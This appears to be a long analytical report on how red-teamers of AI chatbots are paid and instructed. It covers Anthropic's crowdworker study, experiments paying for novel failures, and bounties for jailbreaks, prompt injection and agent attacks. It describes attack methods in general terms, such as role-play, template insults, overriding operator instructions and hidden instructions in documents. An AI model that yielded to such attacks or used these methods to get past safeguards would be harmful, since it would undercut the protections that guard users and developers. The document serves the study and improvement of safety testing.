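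At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By their own account, workers succeeded about 35% of the time. Anthropic later had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Agreement between the worker and the reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the worker's rating.

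The reviewers were doing a kind of backcheck. But Anthropic had set no standard for harm, so when a reviewer and an attacker disagreed, there was no way to tell which of them was wrong.

Anthropic acted on what the workers found by using their choices between pairs of answers to train a second model that scores answers for harm. It used those scores to pick the least harmful of 16 draft answers and to train the chatbot itself. Models trained on the scores became harder to attack as they grew larger. Picking from 16 drafts gave the most resistant models at almost every size, though Ganguli and colleagues thought these models often stayed harmless by dodging the question. In the cases Bogen described, companies heard about a problem and carried on regardless. Anthropic had a stronger reason to respond because it had paid for the attacks to improve the product. But this process could correct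 only the kinds of failure that the workers found.

### Why a template pays

Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers elicited the same failure many times by filling in two blanks in a fixed sentence that asked the chatbot for an insult. Each new pair of words counted as a new attack, and the worker didn't have to think about whether it was useful. The paper attributes this to the incentives on Mechanical Turk, where workers earn more by finishing more tasks in the same time.

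The arithmetic is simple. Take a fee of $8.50 for five conversations, the middle of Anthropic's range, and suppose that an ordinary conversation takes six minutes. The other times are invented:

| Way of working | Minutes per conversation | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 2 | $51.00 |
| Ordinary attack | 6 | $17.00 |
| Slow search for an unusual harm | 20 | $5.10 |

A worker who searches slowly earns a third of the minimum wage, while the one with the template earns more than three times the minimum. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the fee is a bonus of about $1.70 per conversation, with nothing extra for variety or subtlety. Anthropic asked for creativity, but the instruction is weak because workers lose money by following it.

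Piecework made some sense for Anthropic, which needed many paired answers to train its scoring model and collected 17,739 attacks on a single model mainly for that purpose. Paying by the set is a cheap way to get volume. It works much less well for discovering new kinds of failure, because another version of an insult that has already been tried many times adds almost nothing.

It is unclear how much damage the templates did. The documentation published with the data describes many of the template attacks as redundant, but Ganguli and colleagues give no count. They also do not report whether the hourly workers on Upwork used templates less often. That comparison would be imperfect evidence, because Anthropic did not assign people to the two sites at random and only 17 worked through Upwork.

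People with experience of protecting content moderators at large technology firms had advised Anthropic to pay for time rather than by the task, because quotas add stress to work that is already unpleasant. Anthropic followed this advice for the reviewers, all of whom came from Upwork, and explained that its ability to do so depended on each site's payment system. Paying the attackers by the hour would also have removed the reward for using templates, though hourly workers can still be idle. Another remedy is to pay extra for attacks unlike those already collected.

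### The harms that workers looked for

To see what kinds of harm the attacks were after, Anthropic asked the reviewers to give each of the 1,000 transcripts up to two labels from a list of 20. The five most common were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- unethical but non-violent behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

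Attacks aimed at lying and cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common labels. Reviewers also often used "other", a sign that the list of labels did not cover everything people had tried.

These labels cover only about 3% of the collection, all from attacks on two of the twelve models, so the ranking may differ in the rest. Still, the researchers' map of all the attacks also had clusters for offensive and discriminatory material, along with 916 attempts to extract personal information.

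The instructions told workers to make the chatbot say obnoxious and offensive things, and many followed them, which may explain the amount of offensive language. Paying by the task may also have contributed, since an insult is quick to ask for and quick to recognise. The study cannot separate the effect of the fee from that of the instructions.

A more obvious gap is that Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, even though the models were trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found a successful type of attack that was missing from the published collection. Some crowdworkers asked for dangerous technical instructions but, as far as the researchers knew, lacked the expertise to tell whether the answers would work, so a chemist might have rated some of the apparent successes as nonsense.

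A conversation of four exchanges could not show a harm that builds up over months of use, regardless of how much the workers were paid.

### How the wording of instructions affects results

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated, and identifies 13 ways in which their instructions vary. Four concern the text itself: how specific it is about the harm, how long it is, whether it includes examples and whether it defines the harm. The others include the testers' expertise, the time allowed (from thirty minutes to two weeks) and incentives, which for human testers ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to help make AI safer. Two exercises that claim to test the same system for the same harm may therefore have very little in common.

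The researchers then ran a simulation using instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022. They rewrote each exercise's instructions for three broad kinds of harm: loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. Each kind had three versions, one naming the whole category, one naming a part of it, and one adding a single specific harm. This gave 45 sets of instructions (5 × 3 × 3). An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each set and automatically refined them against each of five target models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Another model judged the answers, and 20,812 attacks produced usable results.

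| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named more narrowly | 16.1% |
| One specific harm named | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |

The small recovery for specific harms came entirely from psychological harm, where naming one harm raised the success rate from 16.0% to 22.7%. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, the success rate fell at each step as the instructions became more specific. Against one heavily guarded target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they were more precise. Feffer and colleagues suggest that precise requests triggered the model's safeguards.

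The evidence is stronger for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers varied those experimentally. Length, examples and definitions came largely from the five original texts, which differed in many other ways, so the instructions with definitions may have been worse for other reasons. The statistical result for definitions was also the weakest of the four, and short instructions did better than long ones once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

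Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions strongly shape what red-teaming finds. The differences in the table matter to anyone paying for thousands of attacks, but they are fairly small compared with everything else that affects whether an attack works. The measured features of the instructions accounted for about 6% of the variation in success, and adding the target model, the kind of harm and the source text raised that to about 10%. Success rates are also a poor measure of variety, since a hundred successful attacks may all expose the same weakness.

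Most importantly, the attackers were AI models, which are known to react to details of wording that a person would ignore, and which do not get bored or upset or need the pay. The result therefore applies to human workers only by analogy, and the analogy is poor for definitions. Feffer and colleagues think a definition may lower success by triggering a refusal, which is typical behavior for AI models. A human worker might find a definition helpful, and the low agreement among Anthropic's raters suggests that leaving harm undefined made their ratings less consistent.

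The simulation did not vary incentives either. Changing the source text could change the material the tester had to work with, but nobody was paying the attacker. The study therefore doesn't show whether better instructions would have stopped the template attacks, or whether a worker paid by the task would have read past the first line.

Feffer and colleagues argue that a test cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were not told to look for, a practical conclusion that does not depend on the simulation. A buyer who reads that red-teamers found few problems therefore needs to see their instructions, which published reports often leave out.

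### Who does the attacking

A tester's background may also affect what she notices. Of Anthropic's 324 workers, 115 filled in a survey about themselves. Two-thirds of them had at least a college degree, double the share in the US population. Ten were Black, three were Asian, one was Hispanic, and nobody was under 25. Discrimination was the most common target in the labelled sample, so many of these workers were probably judging insults aimed at groups they did not belong to. Because the survey was anonymous, Anthropic could not check whether background made a difference.

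Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, took the opposite approach and recruited people to test chatbots for prejudice against their own group. The 20 participants, aged 19 to 38, were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and many assume that people who attended them are less able. Each participant received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or $15 to $19 an hour, about what Anthropic's pieceworkers could earn. The fee did not depend on how many attacks they made or whether the attacks worked.

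In 45 minutes of testing, mostly on ChatGPT, the participants made 82 attacks. They judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to classify. Each participant made about one attack every eleven minutes, and the attacks averaged nearly seven exchanges, so they worked more slowly and had longer conversations than Anthropic's crowdworkers. Flat pay may be part of the reason, but the participants also had to document each attack, and they were testing a single subject that mattered to them.

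Participants drew on their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and heard that parents in some districts wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, so he built an attack around such a parent. Participants also objected to answers that an outsider might have accepted. Some answers contained no insult but described discrimination as a fact of life and advised the user to overcome it by personal effort. Participants consistently rated these as harmful because they treated the prejudice as settled. A worker hurrying through five conversations could easily miss this kind of harm.

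Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, so they did not show that insiders find more. They do cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. That research supports including members of the group, but it does not settle whose rating a developer should use.

The study's participants had no financial reason to hurry, but they too reused whatever worked. One made eight attacks, five of which used the same approach with a different character. The researchers had supplied optional templates, which made reuse more likely. Still, people repeat successful methods for reasons other than money, and some repetition is useful because it shows whether a failure is a fluke. Piece rates probably encourage workers to keep repeating an attack long after they have stopped learning from it.

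### Strain and support

Among participants who tested a chatbot for prejudice against their own group, distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between the start and end of the task, and negative feelings rose by almost as much. Participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less highly of their group's standing, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Some began to believe that the chatbot's statements reflected society's hidden opinion.

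Yet 14 participants said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to do it again. Many felt proud of using a painful experience to protect others. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not tell how much of the distress came from seeing one's own group attacked and how much from reading unpleasant material of any kind. They also did not follow participants over time, so they do not know how long the effects lasted.

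Anthropic reported a much happier workforce. Its reviewers gave "upset" an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several wrote that the work was fun. But the survey drew 49 responses from a pool of only 15 people, all paid by the hour and in daily contact with the research staff through a chat channel. Ganguli and colleagues say surveys and informal feedback showed that the attackers also enjoyed their task, but they publish no figures for that much larger group, most of whom were paid by the task.

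Other research suggests that such support is far from universal. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowdworkers are less likely than employees to have access to a human resources department or mental health care, and have little recourse if the work harms them. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers consistently said that their organisations failed to acknowledge the psychological toll of the work. One said that managers had moved men off testing AI pornography after the men complained of discomfort, until women were doing all of it.

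There is more evidence on content moderators, who review disturbing material for online platforms and are often paid per item. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) found signs that some moderators have a higher risk of mental health problems, though it does not claim that the job is the cause. It suggests extending protections for moderators to red-teamers. The need for such protections may be growing. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports that crowdworkers increasingly get complex and sensitive tasks, including simulating harmful behaviour, as software takes over routine labelling.

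Protecting workers can narrow what they test. Anthropic told its workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and avoid any subject they found upsetting. The advice was reasonable, but it may be one reason why child abuse and self-harm were rare in the labelled sample. A developer that wants those subjects covered cannot expect workers paid $1.70 a conversation to choose them unprompted. It needs people who have agreed to work on them, with training and support.

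The form of payment matters too. Kim and colleagues promised the full fee to anyone who stopped early, and one participant stopped ten minutes before the end. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers for each completed set of five conversations, so a worker who found the third conversation distressing had a financial reason to continue.

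## An experiment in paying red-teamers for new kinds of failure

One possible remedy for template attacks like those of Anthropic's crowdworkers is to pay more for failures that nobody has found yet. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, tried this in two online experiments, in April and July 2025. The three economists, from the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. On average, novelty pay produced milder failures that were no more varied, although the economists had expected failures that were both harmful and varied.

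The 2025 paper is an unfinished draft. A fuller version, with the same three co-authors, became a chapter of Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026), which he defended in June 2026. The chapter adds tables that the draft lacked and withdraws one of the draft's more encouraging conclusions.

### Scoring harassment and novelty

The researchers recruited 521 people for the first experiment and 554 for the second through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. All lived in the United States and had agreed to see harmful material. After a five-question test on the instructions, each person held three conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it produce harassing text, by any method they liked. This took about half an hour, and participants earned an average of £6.41 an hour in the first experiment and £9.79 in the second.

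Software scored every answer from the chatbot as soon as it appeared. The harassment score came from OpenAI's moderation system, which rates text from 0 to 1 according to whether it "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target".

The novelty score measured how far an answer was from everything the group had already found. Another OpenAI model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two answers was

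1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between their embeddings, treated as arrows in a space of 1,536 dimensions. Two answers with the same meaning have a distance near 0, and two unrelated ones a distance near 1. An answer's novelty was its distance from its nearest neighbour among all earlier answers in the same experimental group. If three earlier answers lay at distances of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.2, the novelty score was 0.2. Answers from the current conversation did not count, so a tester could refine an attack without losing credit for it.

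The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or a treatment group. The control group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus based on it, while the treatment group saw both scores and earned a bonus based on the two combined. In each conversation, the bonus depended only on the highest-earning answer.

### What the bonus rules rewarded

Write h for harassment, n for novelty on the 0-to-1 scale, and b for a fixed sum of money. The bonuses were:

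- control group, both experiments: b × h
- treatment group, first experiment: b × h × n
- treatment group, second experiment: b × h × (1 + n)

Walter explains that the researchers rescaled novelty to run from 1 to 2 in the second experiment. The last formula assumes that they did this by adding 1.

The researchers used two pay rules because paying for novelty also changes how much people earn. Under the first rule, a treatment participant could never earn more than a control participant for an equally harassing answer, and usually earned much less, so low pay might explain a poor result in the treatment group. Under the second rule, treatment participants always earned at least as much, so low pay could not be the reason.

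But adding 1 also weakened the reward for novelty relative to harassment. Take a familiar attack that scores 0.8 for harassment and 0.2 for novelty, and a new one that scores 0.3 and 0.7. With b set to 1, the bonuses are:

| Rule | Familiar attack | New attack | Harassment the new attack needs to pay as well as the familiar one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| First experiment, treatment | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
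| Second experiment, treatment | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The new attack pays more under the first rule, but the familiar one pays nearly twice as much under the second. The second experiment therefore combined a smaller reward for novelty with a higher level of pay, and either change could have caused a difference between the two experiments. A cleaner test would have kept the first rule and tripled b, making the bonuses 0.48 for the familiar attack and 0.63 for the new one, the same ratio as before.

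The researchers judged both experiments by h × n, which they call novelty-weighted harassment, but in the second they paid participants according to h × (1 + n). A treatment participant who chose the familiar attack would have raised her pay from 0.51 to 0.96 but lowered her measured performance from 0.21 to 0.16. This can't fully explain a poor result, because the control group's pay rule favoured familiar attacks even more strongly.

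### Less harassment and no more novelty

For each conversation, the researchers took the answer with the highest novelty-weighted harassment, and then averaged each person's three results. These are the group means that Walter reports:

| | First experiment, control | First experiment, treatment | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
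| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

Novelty-weighted harassment was about a fifth lower in the treatment group in both experiments. Harassment fell by more than a fifth, and novelty hardly changed.

The 2025 draft gives p-values of 0.025 and 0.037 for the fall in novelty-weighted harassment. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the treatment had no effect. These come from one-sided tests, which count only gaps in one direction, and the researchers had predicted a gap in the other. Two-sided tests, which are fairer here, give 0.050 and 0.074. Walter calls both results significant, but by the usual threshold of 0.05 the first is borderline and the second is not significant. Still, the results come from two separate experiments that pointed the same way, and combining their p-values by a standard method gives about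 0.008, so chance is unlikely to explain the pair. The evidence for the fall in harassment itself is stronger, with two-sided values of 0.005 and 0.016.

Results were less consistent for answers from late in each experiment. Novelty scores depend on timing, because an answer that seems new on the first morning may resemble many others by the last. The researchers therefore looked separately at the final 5%, 10% and 15% of answers, when the pool was changing slowly. In the first experiment, the treatment group's shortfall was much larger than before (0.041 against 0.112 in the final 15%). In the second, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

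The treatment group's messages were more diverse in both experiments, but only very slightly. The researchers measured diversity as the average distance of a group's messages from that group's centre. It was 0.9241 for the treatment group and 0.9212 for the other group in the first experiment, and 0.9252 and 0.9237 in the second. With thousands of messages, even a difference this small is statistically significant, but it doesn't mean that participants tested in very different ways.

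The draft showed no consistent gain in the diversity of the chatbot's answers, and the gains in the later version are small and statistically weak, possibly because a chatbot may refuse many different requests in much the same words.

### The disappearing efficiency gain

The draft also reported that novelty pay made red-teaming more efficient in the first experiment, measured by novelty-weighted harassment per euro of bonus. In the second experiment, novelty pay made it less efficient.

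The treatment looks cheap in the first experiment and expensive in the second almost entirely because of the payment formulas. Suppose both groups had written identical messages, with a typical novelty of 0.36. In the first experiment, the treatment group earned b × h × n for producing h × n, so a unit of novelty-weighted harassment would have cost exactly b. The control group earned b × h for the same output, so a unit would have cost b/0.36, or about 2.8b. In the second experiment, the treatment group's cost per unit would have been b × 1.36/0.36, or about 3.8b.

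Walter reached the same view, and now describes the first experiment's gain as an artefact of the payment scheme.

### Removing the weak answers

Many answers scored close to zero for harassment, and the treatment group had more of these. A strange but harmless answer is no use to a developer, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only answers that scored at least 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for harassment.

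The results were better among answers that met a minimum score. The treatment group's answers were significantly more novel in seven of eight comparisons, which covered four minimum scores in each of two experiments. Among answers scoring at least 0.5, for example, the treatment group's average novelty was 0.425 in the first experiment and 0.419 in the second, compared with 0.406 and 0.403 for the control group. Novelty-weighted harassment was significantly higher in four of the eight comparisons. Walter concludes that paying for novelty can steer testers towards unexplored areas, provided the buyer sets a minimum standard of quality.

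This may be right, but the comparison is weaker than the main one. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but novelty pay then affected whose answers passed a floor. If weaker testers couldn't manage the extra task, the treatment answers left in the comparison would come disproportionately from strong testers, who might have found more novel failures under any pay rule. There is a hint of this in the first experiment, where the treatment group's answers were less harassing overall but more harassing among those above the 0.5 floor. An average also doesn't show how many distinct, serious failures each group found, which a buyer would want to know.

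No one in the experiments worked under a floor, either. Participants might have behaved differently if they had known that mild answers paid nothing. A floor of 0.5 would also mean that the new attack in the example earned nothing. The first sign of an unfamiliar failure may well be faint, and a tester who is paid only for strong results has little reason to pursue it.

### Why novelty pay may have backfired

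Walter thinks that most participants could not pursue two goals at once. He points out that the treatment group got answers that were less harassing even when it used the same methods as the control group. The researchers had an AI model categorize the methods. In the first experiment, for instance, testers who asked the chatbot to play a character got an average harassment score of 0.44 in the treatment group and 0.52 in the control group.

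Lower effort may have contributed to the treatment group's worse results in the first experiment. Treatment participants averaged about 8.5 messages per conversation, significantly fewer than the control group's 9.3. Their bonus scores averaged 0.072, less than a third of the control group's average. In the second experiment, the treatment group still did worse even though the two groups sent almost the same number of messages, so effort is unlikely to be the main cause.

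The novelty score was also a poor guide because it showed testers how far they were from earlier discoveries but not which direction to go. Rehse and colleagues suggest that people may share beliefs about what counts as unusual, in which case everyone who tries to be original will try similar things. The score also gives less encouragement as the pool of discoveries grows. Automated red-teaming has a similar problem. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that rewarding an attacking model for distance from its past attacks leads to stagnation as the record of attacks grows.

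Performance was weaker because testers apparently could not turn effort into novelty. The multitask problem does not explain this result, since the researchers measured and rewarded both harassment and novelty. Measuring the neglected task is therefore not enough if people don't know how to do it.

Paying for originality has worked better in writing. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two preregistered trials, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches. Some could use an AI assistant. Half of the participants competed for bonuses for the most original work, and the rest earned bonuses for technical quality. Among those with the assistant, the originality group wrote more diverse texts of slightly lower quality, though the difference in diversity was statistically significant only in the larger trial. These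 writers kept using the assistant but copied less of its text word for word.

A writer can make a story more original by changing it, but a red-teamer who changes an attack may find that it no longer works. The bonuses also differed. Jo and Raghavan awarded their originality bonus by competition, based on originality alone, while their quality bonus went to anyone who met the standard. Their result suggests that people respond to pay for novelty when they can produce something novel.

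### Skill mattered more than the bonus

Participants who had earned above-median bonuses produced nearly all of the novelty-weighted harassment in both groups. This is partly to be expected, because those bonuses rewarded similar results. Even so, the money spent recruiting the lower half yielded almost none of it. Novelty pay did not improve the upper half's results either.

Most testers relied on methods that seldom worked well. They used hate speech in 37% to 48% of conversations and insults in 36% to 41%. Indirect approaches, such as role-play, were less common but scored much higher. The most successful method was to ask for more examples or nastier ones, but its ranking may overstate how well it works, because a tester usually asks for a nastier version only after the chatbot has already produced a nasty one. Walter recommends choosing skilled testers and teaching them effective methods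 before adjusting the bonus. This is plausible, though the experiments did not compare trained testers with untrained ones.

### Limits of the experiments

The chatbot was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small, early model from Mistral AI. The researchers chose it because its safeguards were loose enough that even amateurs could sometimes break them. Against a well-guarded system, most of these participants would probably have scored near zero under any rule. Professional red-teamers, with weeks to work and a better sense of what others have tried, might make more use of a novelty score.

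The automated judge is also a problem. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a discussion on the forum of the training company DeepLearning.AI, quotes documentation that describes the scores as the classifier's confidence that a text breaks the rules. An answer that scores 0.8 is therefore not necessarily twice as harmful as one that scores 0.4, and an obvious playground insult could score higher than a subtle, credible threat. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for programmers, recommends the system for tasks such as filtering content or sending a request for review. Those tasks need a sensible cut-off, but the experiments multiplied the score by another number and paid people the result.

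The novelty score had a similar weakness because it measured the subject and meaning of an answer but not the flaw that produced it. In the draft's example, a text about sport scores highly if all the earlier ones were about politics. An insult to a footballer would then count as new even if the tester had used the same trick to get an insult to a senator. Average novelty was about the same whichever method testers used, so the bonus gave them little reason to look for a new method.

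Participants in these experiments searched only for new varieties of harassment, a familiar harm, and the judge could not have recognised any other kind. A tester who noticed that the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice would have earned almost nothing for it. The experiments therefore offer no evidence on whether paying for novelty helps people discover harms that nobody has thought to define, which is what a buyer would most want it to do.

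The 2025 draft deserves caution because it contains notes such as "[To do]", refers to missing tables, and twice describes the experiments as having "over 200 participants". The larger counts of 521 and 554 participants appear to be correct, since the thesis reports 1,563 conversations in the first experiment and 1,662 in the second, exactly three per participant.

### The market the researchers had in mind

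The experiments tested one part of a larger plan. In April 2024, Rehse, Valet and Walter argued in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* that red-teaming needed deliberate rules like those economists write for auctions and other markets. The European Union had just decided to require adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models but had not settled how to do it.

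Testing can never rule out bad behaviour because nobody can try every possible message, so developers who test their own models have no clear point at which to stop. Rehse and colleagues propose measuring how difficult it is to produce a given kind of bad behaviour in a given setting, based on the money or skill testers need. The setting matters because invented facts are welcome in a novel but harmful in political news. A regulator could then decide how difficult producing the behaviour must be, much as regulators decide what risks are acceptable in other products.

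The plan separates four roles:

- Red-teamers attack the model and earn more for failures that are more harmful or more novel.
- Validators check that an attack fits the agreed setting, that the answer really is unwanted, and how serious it is.
- An organiser recruits both groups, provides the software and is independent of the developer.
- The developer supplies the model and pays the bill.

Separate validators would correct a weakness in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, where attackers rated their own success. If red-teamers earn a bonus for each failure, making the developer pay the bonuses gives it a reason to fix its model beforehand. The proposal also calls for standard reports, so that developers cannot publish only the flattering results, and for subsidies to help small firms with the cost.

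The experiments support rather little of this. They show that software can score attacks and update bonuses in real time for hundreds of people, and that testers don't need to grade themselves. They also count against the simplest pay rule, in which the organiser multiplies harm by novelty and hopes that testers will balance the two. Walter suggests instead using a quality floor, a map of what others have already found, or separate stages in which testers first look for promising areas and then try to produce serious failures there. The staged version resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate tasks that are hard to reward together. Nobody has yet compared these alternatives with the rules that failed.

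The experiments also do not show whether paying testers for harmful answers works better than paying for their time. They compared two ways of paying for findings. Both groups earned a bonus for harassing answers, and no group worked for a flat fee.

The researchers ran the experiments themselves with money from a foundation, without human validators, an independent organiser or payment by the developer. The organiser's independence looks doubtful because the developer would commission it under the proposal. Rehse and colleagues cite financial audits as a precedent for making the developer pay. An organiser that wants to be hired again would have a reason to recruit weak testers or strict validators, either of which would also reduce the developer's bill. A regulator could add the random assignment and central fund from the Gujarat experiment to this plan without changing the roles of the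 red-teamers or validators.

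## Bounties and prizes for successful attacks

Developers already pay outsiders for successful attacks, under simpler rules than those of the market Rehse and colleagues proposed. In most schemes, one company writes the rules, judges the claims and pays the rewards. The rules matter as much as the size of the prize because they determine which failures qualify for a reward.

### The rules of a bounty

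Every bounty has a scope, which defines the failures that count. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), for example, offered up to $15,000 for new "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards across a wide range of topics. Because "a wide range" is vague, Anthropic specified that a jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

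OpenAI (2025) used the same kind of test in July 2025, with ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Entrants know exactly what they have to prove, and there is less to dispute afterwards. But an attack that gets the model to answer only nine of the ten questions does not win the main prize, and neither does one that works only on equally dangerous questions outside the list.

Someone then has to judge the proof. A developer that judges claims for its own bounty saves money whenever it rejects one, though researchers who feel cheated may stop submitting attacks.

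Bounties also need a rule for duplicates. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten questions answered with a single prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. It could also give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. OpenAI (2025) repeated these terms for GPT-5 a few weeks later. Paying only the first finder means the developer doesn't pay twice for the same failure. It also rewards novelty, though more crudely than the score in Rehse and colleagues' experiments. But attackers risk working for a month, coming second and earning nothing.

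Finally, the developer decides who may enter and what they may publish. OpenAI limited both of these bounties to people it had invited or approved, and bound them by a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message. There is an obvious reason to keep a working method of extracting weapons advice secret, but the agreement also covers findings, so an entrant who beat the safeguards could not tell the public that the safeguards had failed.

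### A shared pot for 127 workers

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounty that OpenAI used to test a method for training a model to keep following its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. For example, the operator might tell the model never to reveal a four-digit PIN or use a certain word.

The researchers hired 127 remote workers across the United States, whose education ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD. The workers attacked three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a retrained version of it, and the retrained version with a monitor that blocked answers it classified as breaking the rules. The researchers asked each worker to attack ten of the 57 combinations of the three systems and 19 task types.

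Workers received base pay, but the paper does not specify how much. The researchers also set a bounty on each combination, worth $30 for every worker assigned to it, and distributed it among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510, all of which would go to a sole winner. The paper does not say whether multiple winners received equal shares. If they did, 17 winners would receive $30 each.

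Suppose that n workers attack a combination and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A winner's average share is then

30 × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

The last column of this table applies the formula to 17 workers, using the success rates that Guo and colleagues report:

| System | Tasks on which the worker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Winner's average share, calculated |
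|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 32.8 | $83 |
| Retrained model | 11.7% | 52.4 | $225 |
| Retrained model with monitor | 7.1% | 43.1 | $302 |

With a shared pot, the reward for each success rises with difficulty, and nobody has to estimate the difficulty beforehand. At a fixed price of $83 per success, a worker facing the monitored system could expect to earn about $6 per task. The shared pot raises that to about $21.

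The pot also discourages workers from helping each other. If a sole winner passed her method to one colleague, her share would fall from $510 to $255. Guo and colleagues chose the pot partly for this reason, because they wanted to measure what individuals could do and shared methods would have inflated the results. Unlike a prize for the first finder, the pot pays every successful worker, even if they all use the same trick. It is a good way to learn how many people can break a system, but it gives workers little reason to look for a second weakness.

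Guo and colleagues take the higher number of attempts against the stronger defences as a sign of greater effort. That may be partly right, but if workers stopped once they had succeeded, a harder system would collect more attempts anyway. Attempts also fell from 52 to 43 when the researchers added the monitor, although a win was probably worth more, so some workers may have given up. No group worked without the bounty, so the study can't show how much the money added. The 127 workers, with ten combinations each, should have produced 1,270 tasks, but the results cover 804, and the difference is unexplained. If workers abandoned the missing tasks, the true success rates would be lower.

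Paying the winners was simple because each task came with a short program that could check the answer. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that could be checked this way, and left out jailbreaks because a program could not judge them objectively. They also give examples of an AI judge marking an attack as successful when the model had followed its operator's instructions, so a bounty that relied on that judge would have paid for failed attacks.

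### Seven experts paid for their time

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues instead paid red-teamers for their time. For *Render Before Reading* (September 2026), a study of a defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents, they recruited seven experienced red-teamers through a specialist company. The red-teamers worked 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, about 20 an hour. Of these, 386 succeeded against at least one model, with or without the defence, at a cost of about $52 per success.

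These experts clearly did not need a bonus for each success to keep working. The multitask model leaves open how much effort people make for a flat fee, and these specialists, whom the researchers had picked for their record, made a lot. But the number of strategies measures activity. Many of the 386 successes may exploit the same weakness, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how many are distinct.

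The two studies do not show that hourly pay is cheaper than a bounty. Zhang and colleagues counted successful strategies, while Guo and colleagues counted tasks on which a worker succeeded at least once. The tasks, the models and the attackers' experience also differed, and OpenAI's base pay is unknown.

The flat fee did pay for a search of known size. Even if all the attacks had failed, a reader would know that seven experts had spent 144 hours trying. Zhang and colleagues replayed the successful strategies on 42 banking tasks, with and without the defence. Without it, 97.6% of the tasks had at least one strategy that succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The defence reduced that share to 7.1%. Against the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the defence reduced it only from 14.3% to 11.9%.

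### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

OpenAI's oldest and best-paid bounty is for conventional security flaws, such as one that lets an attacker take over an account. The company raised the rewards in November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports base payments of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* adds that the $172,000 is an example from OpenAI, not a sum it has paid. Researchers who supply a reproducible demonstration can earn 15% extra.

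OpenAI opened a separate bounty for AI safety in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It mostly covers agents, meaning AI systems that browse the web or act on a user's behalf. Outsiders can earn a reward by showing that text planted by an attacker makes an agent do something harmful or leak the user's information at least 50% of the time. They can also report other harmful actions by agents, but must show "plausible and material harm". The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's own secrets and ways around its account controls, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can take specific steps to fix them. The maximum reward was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

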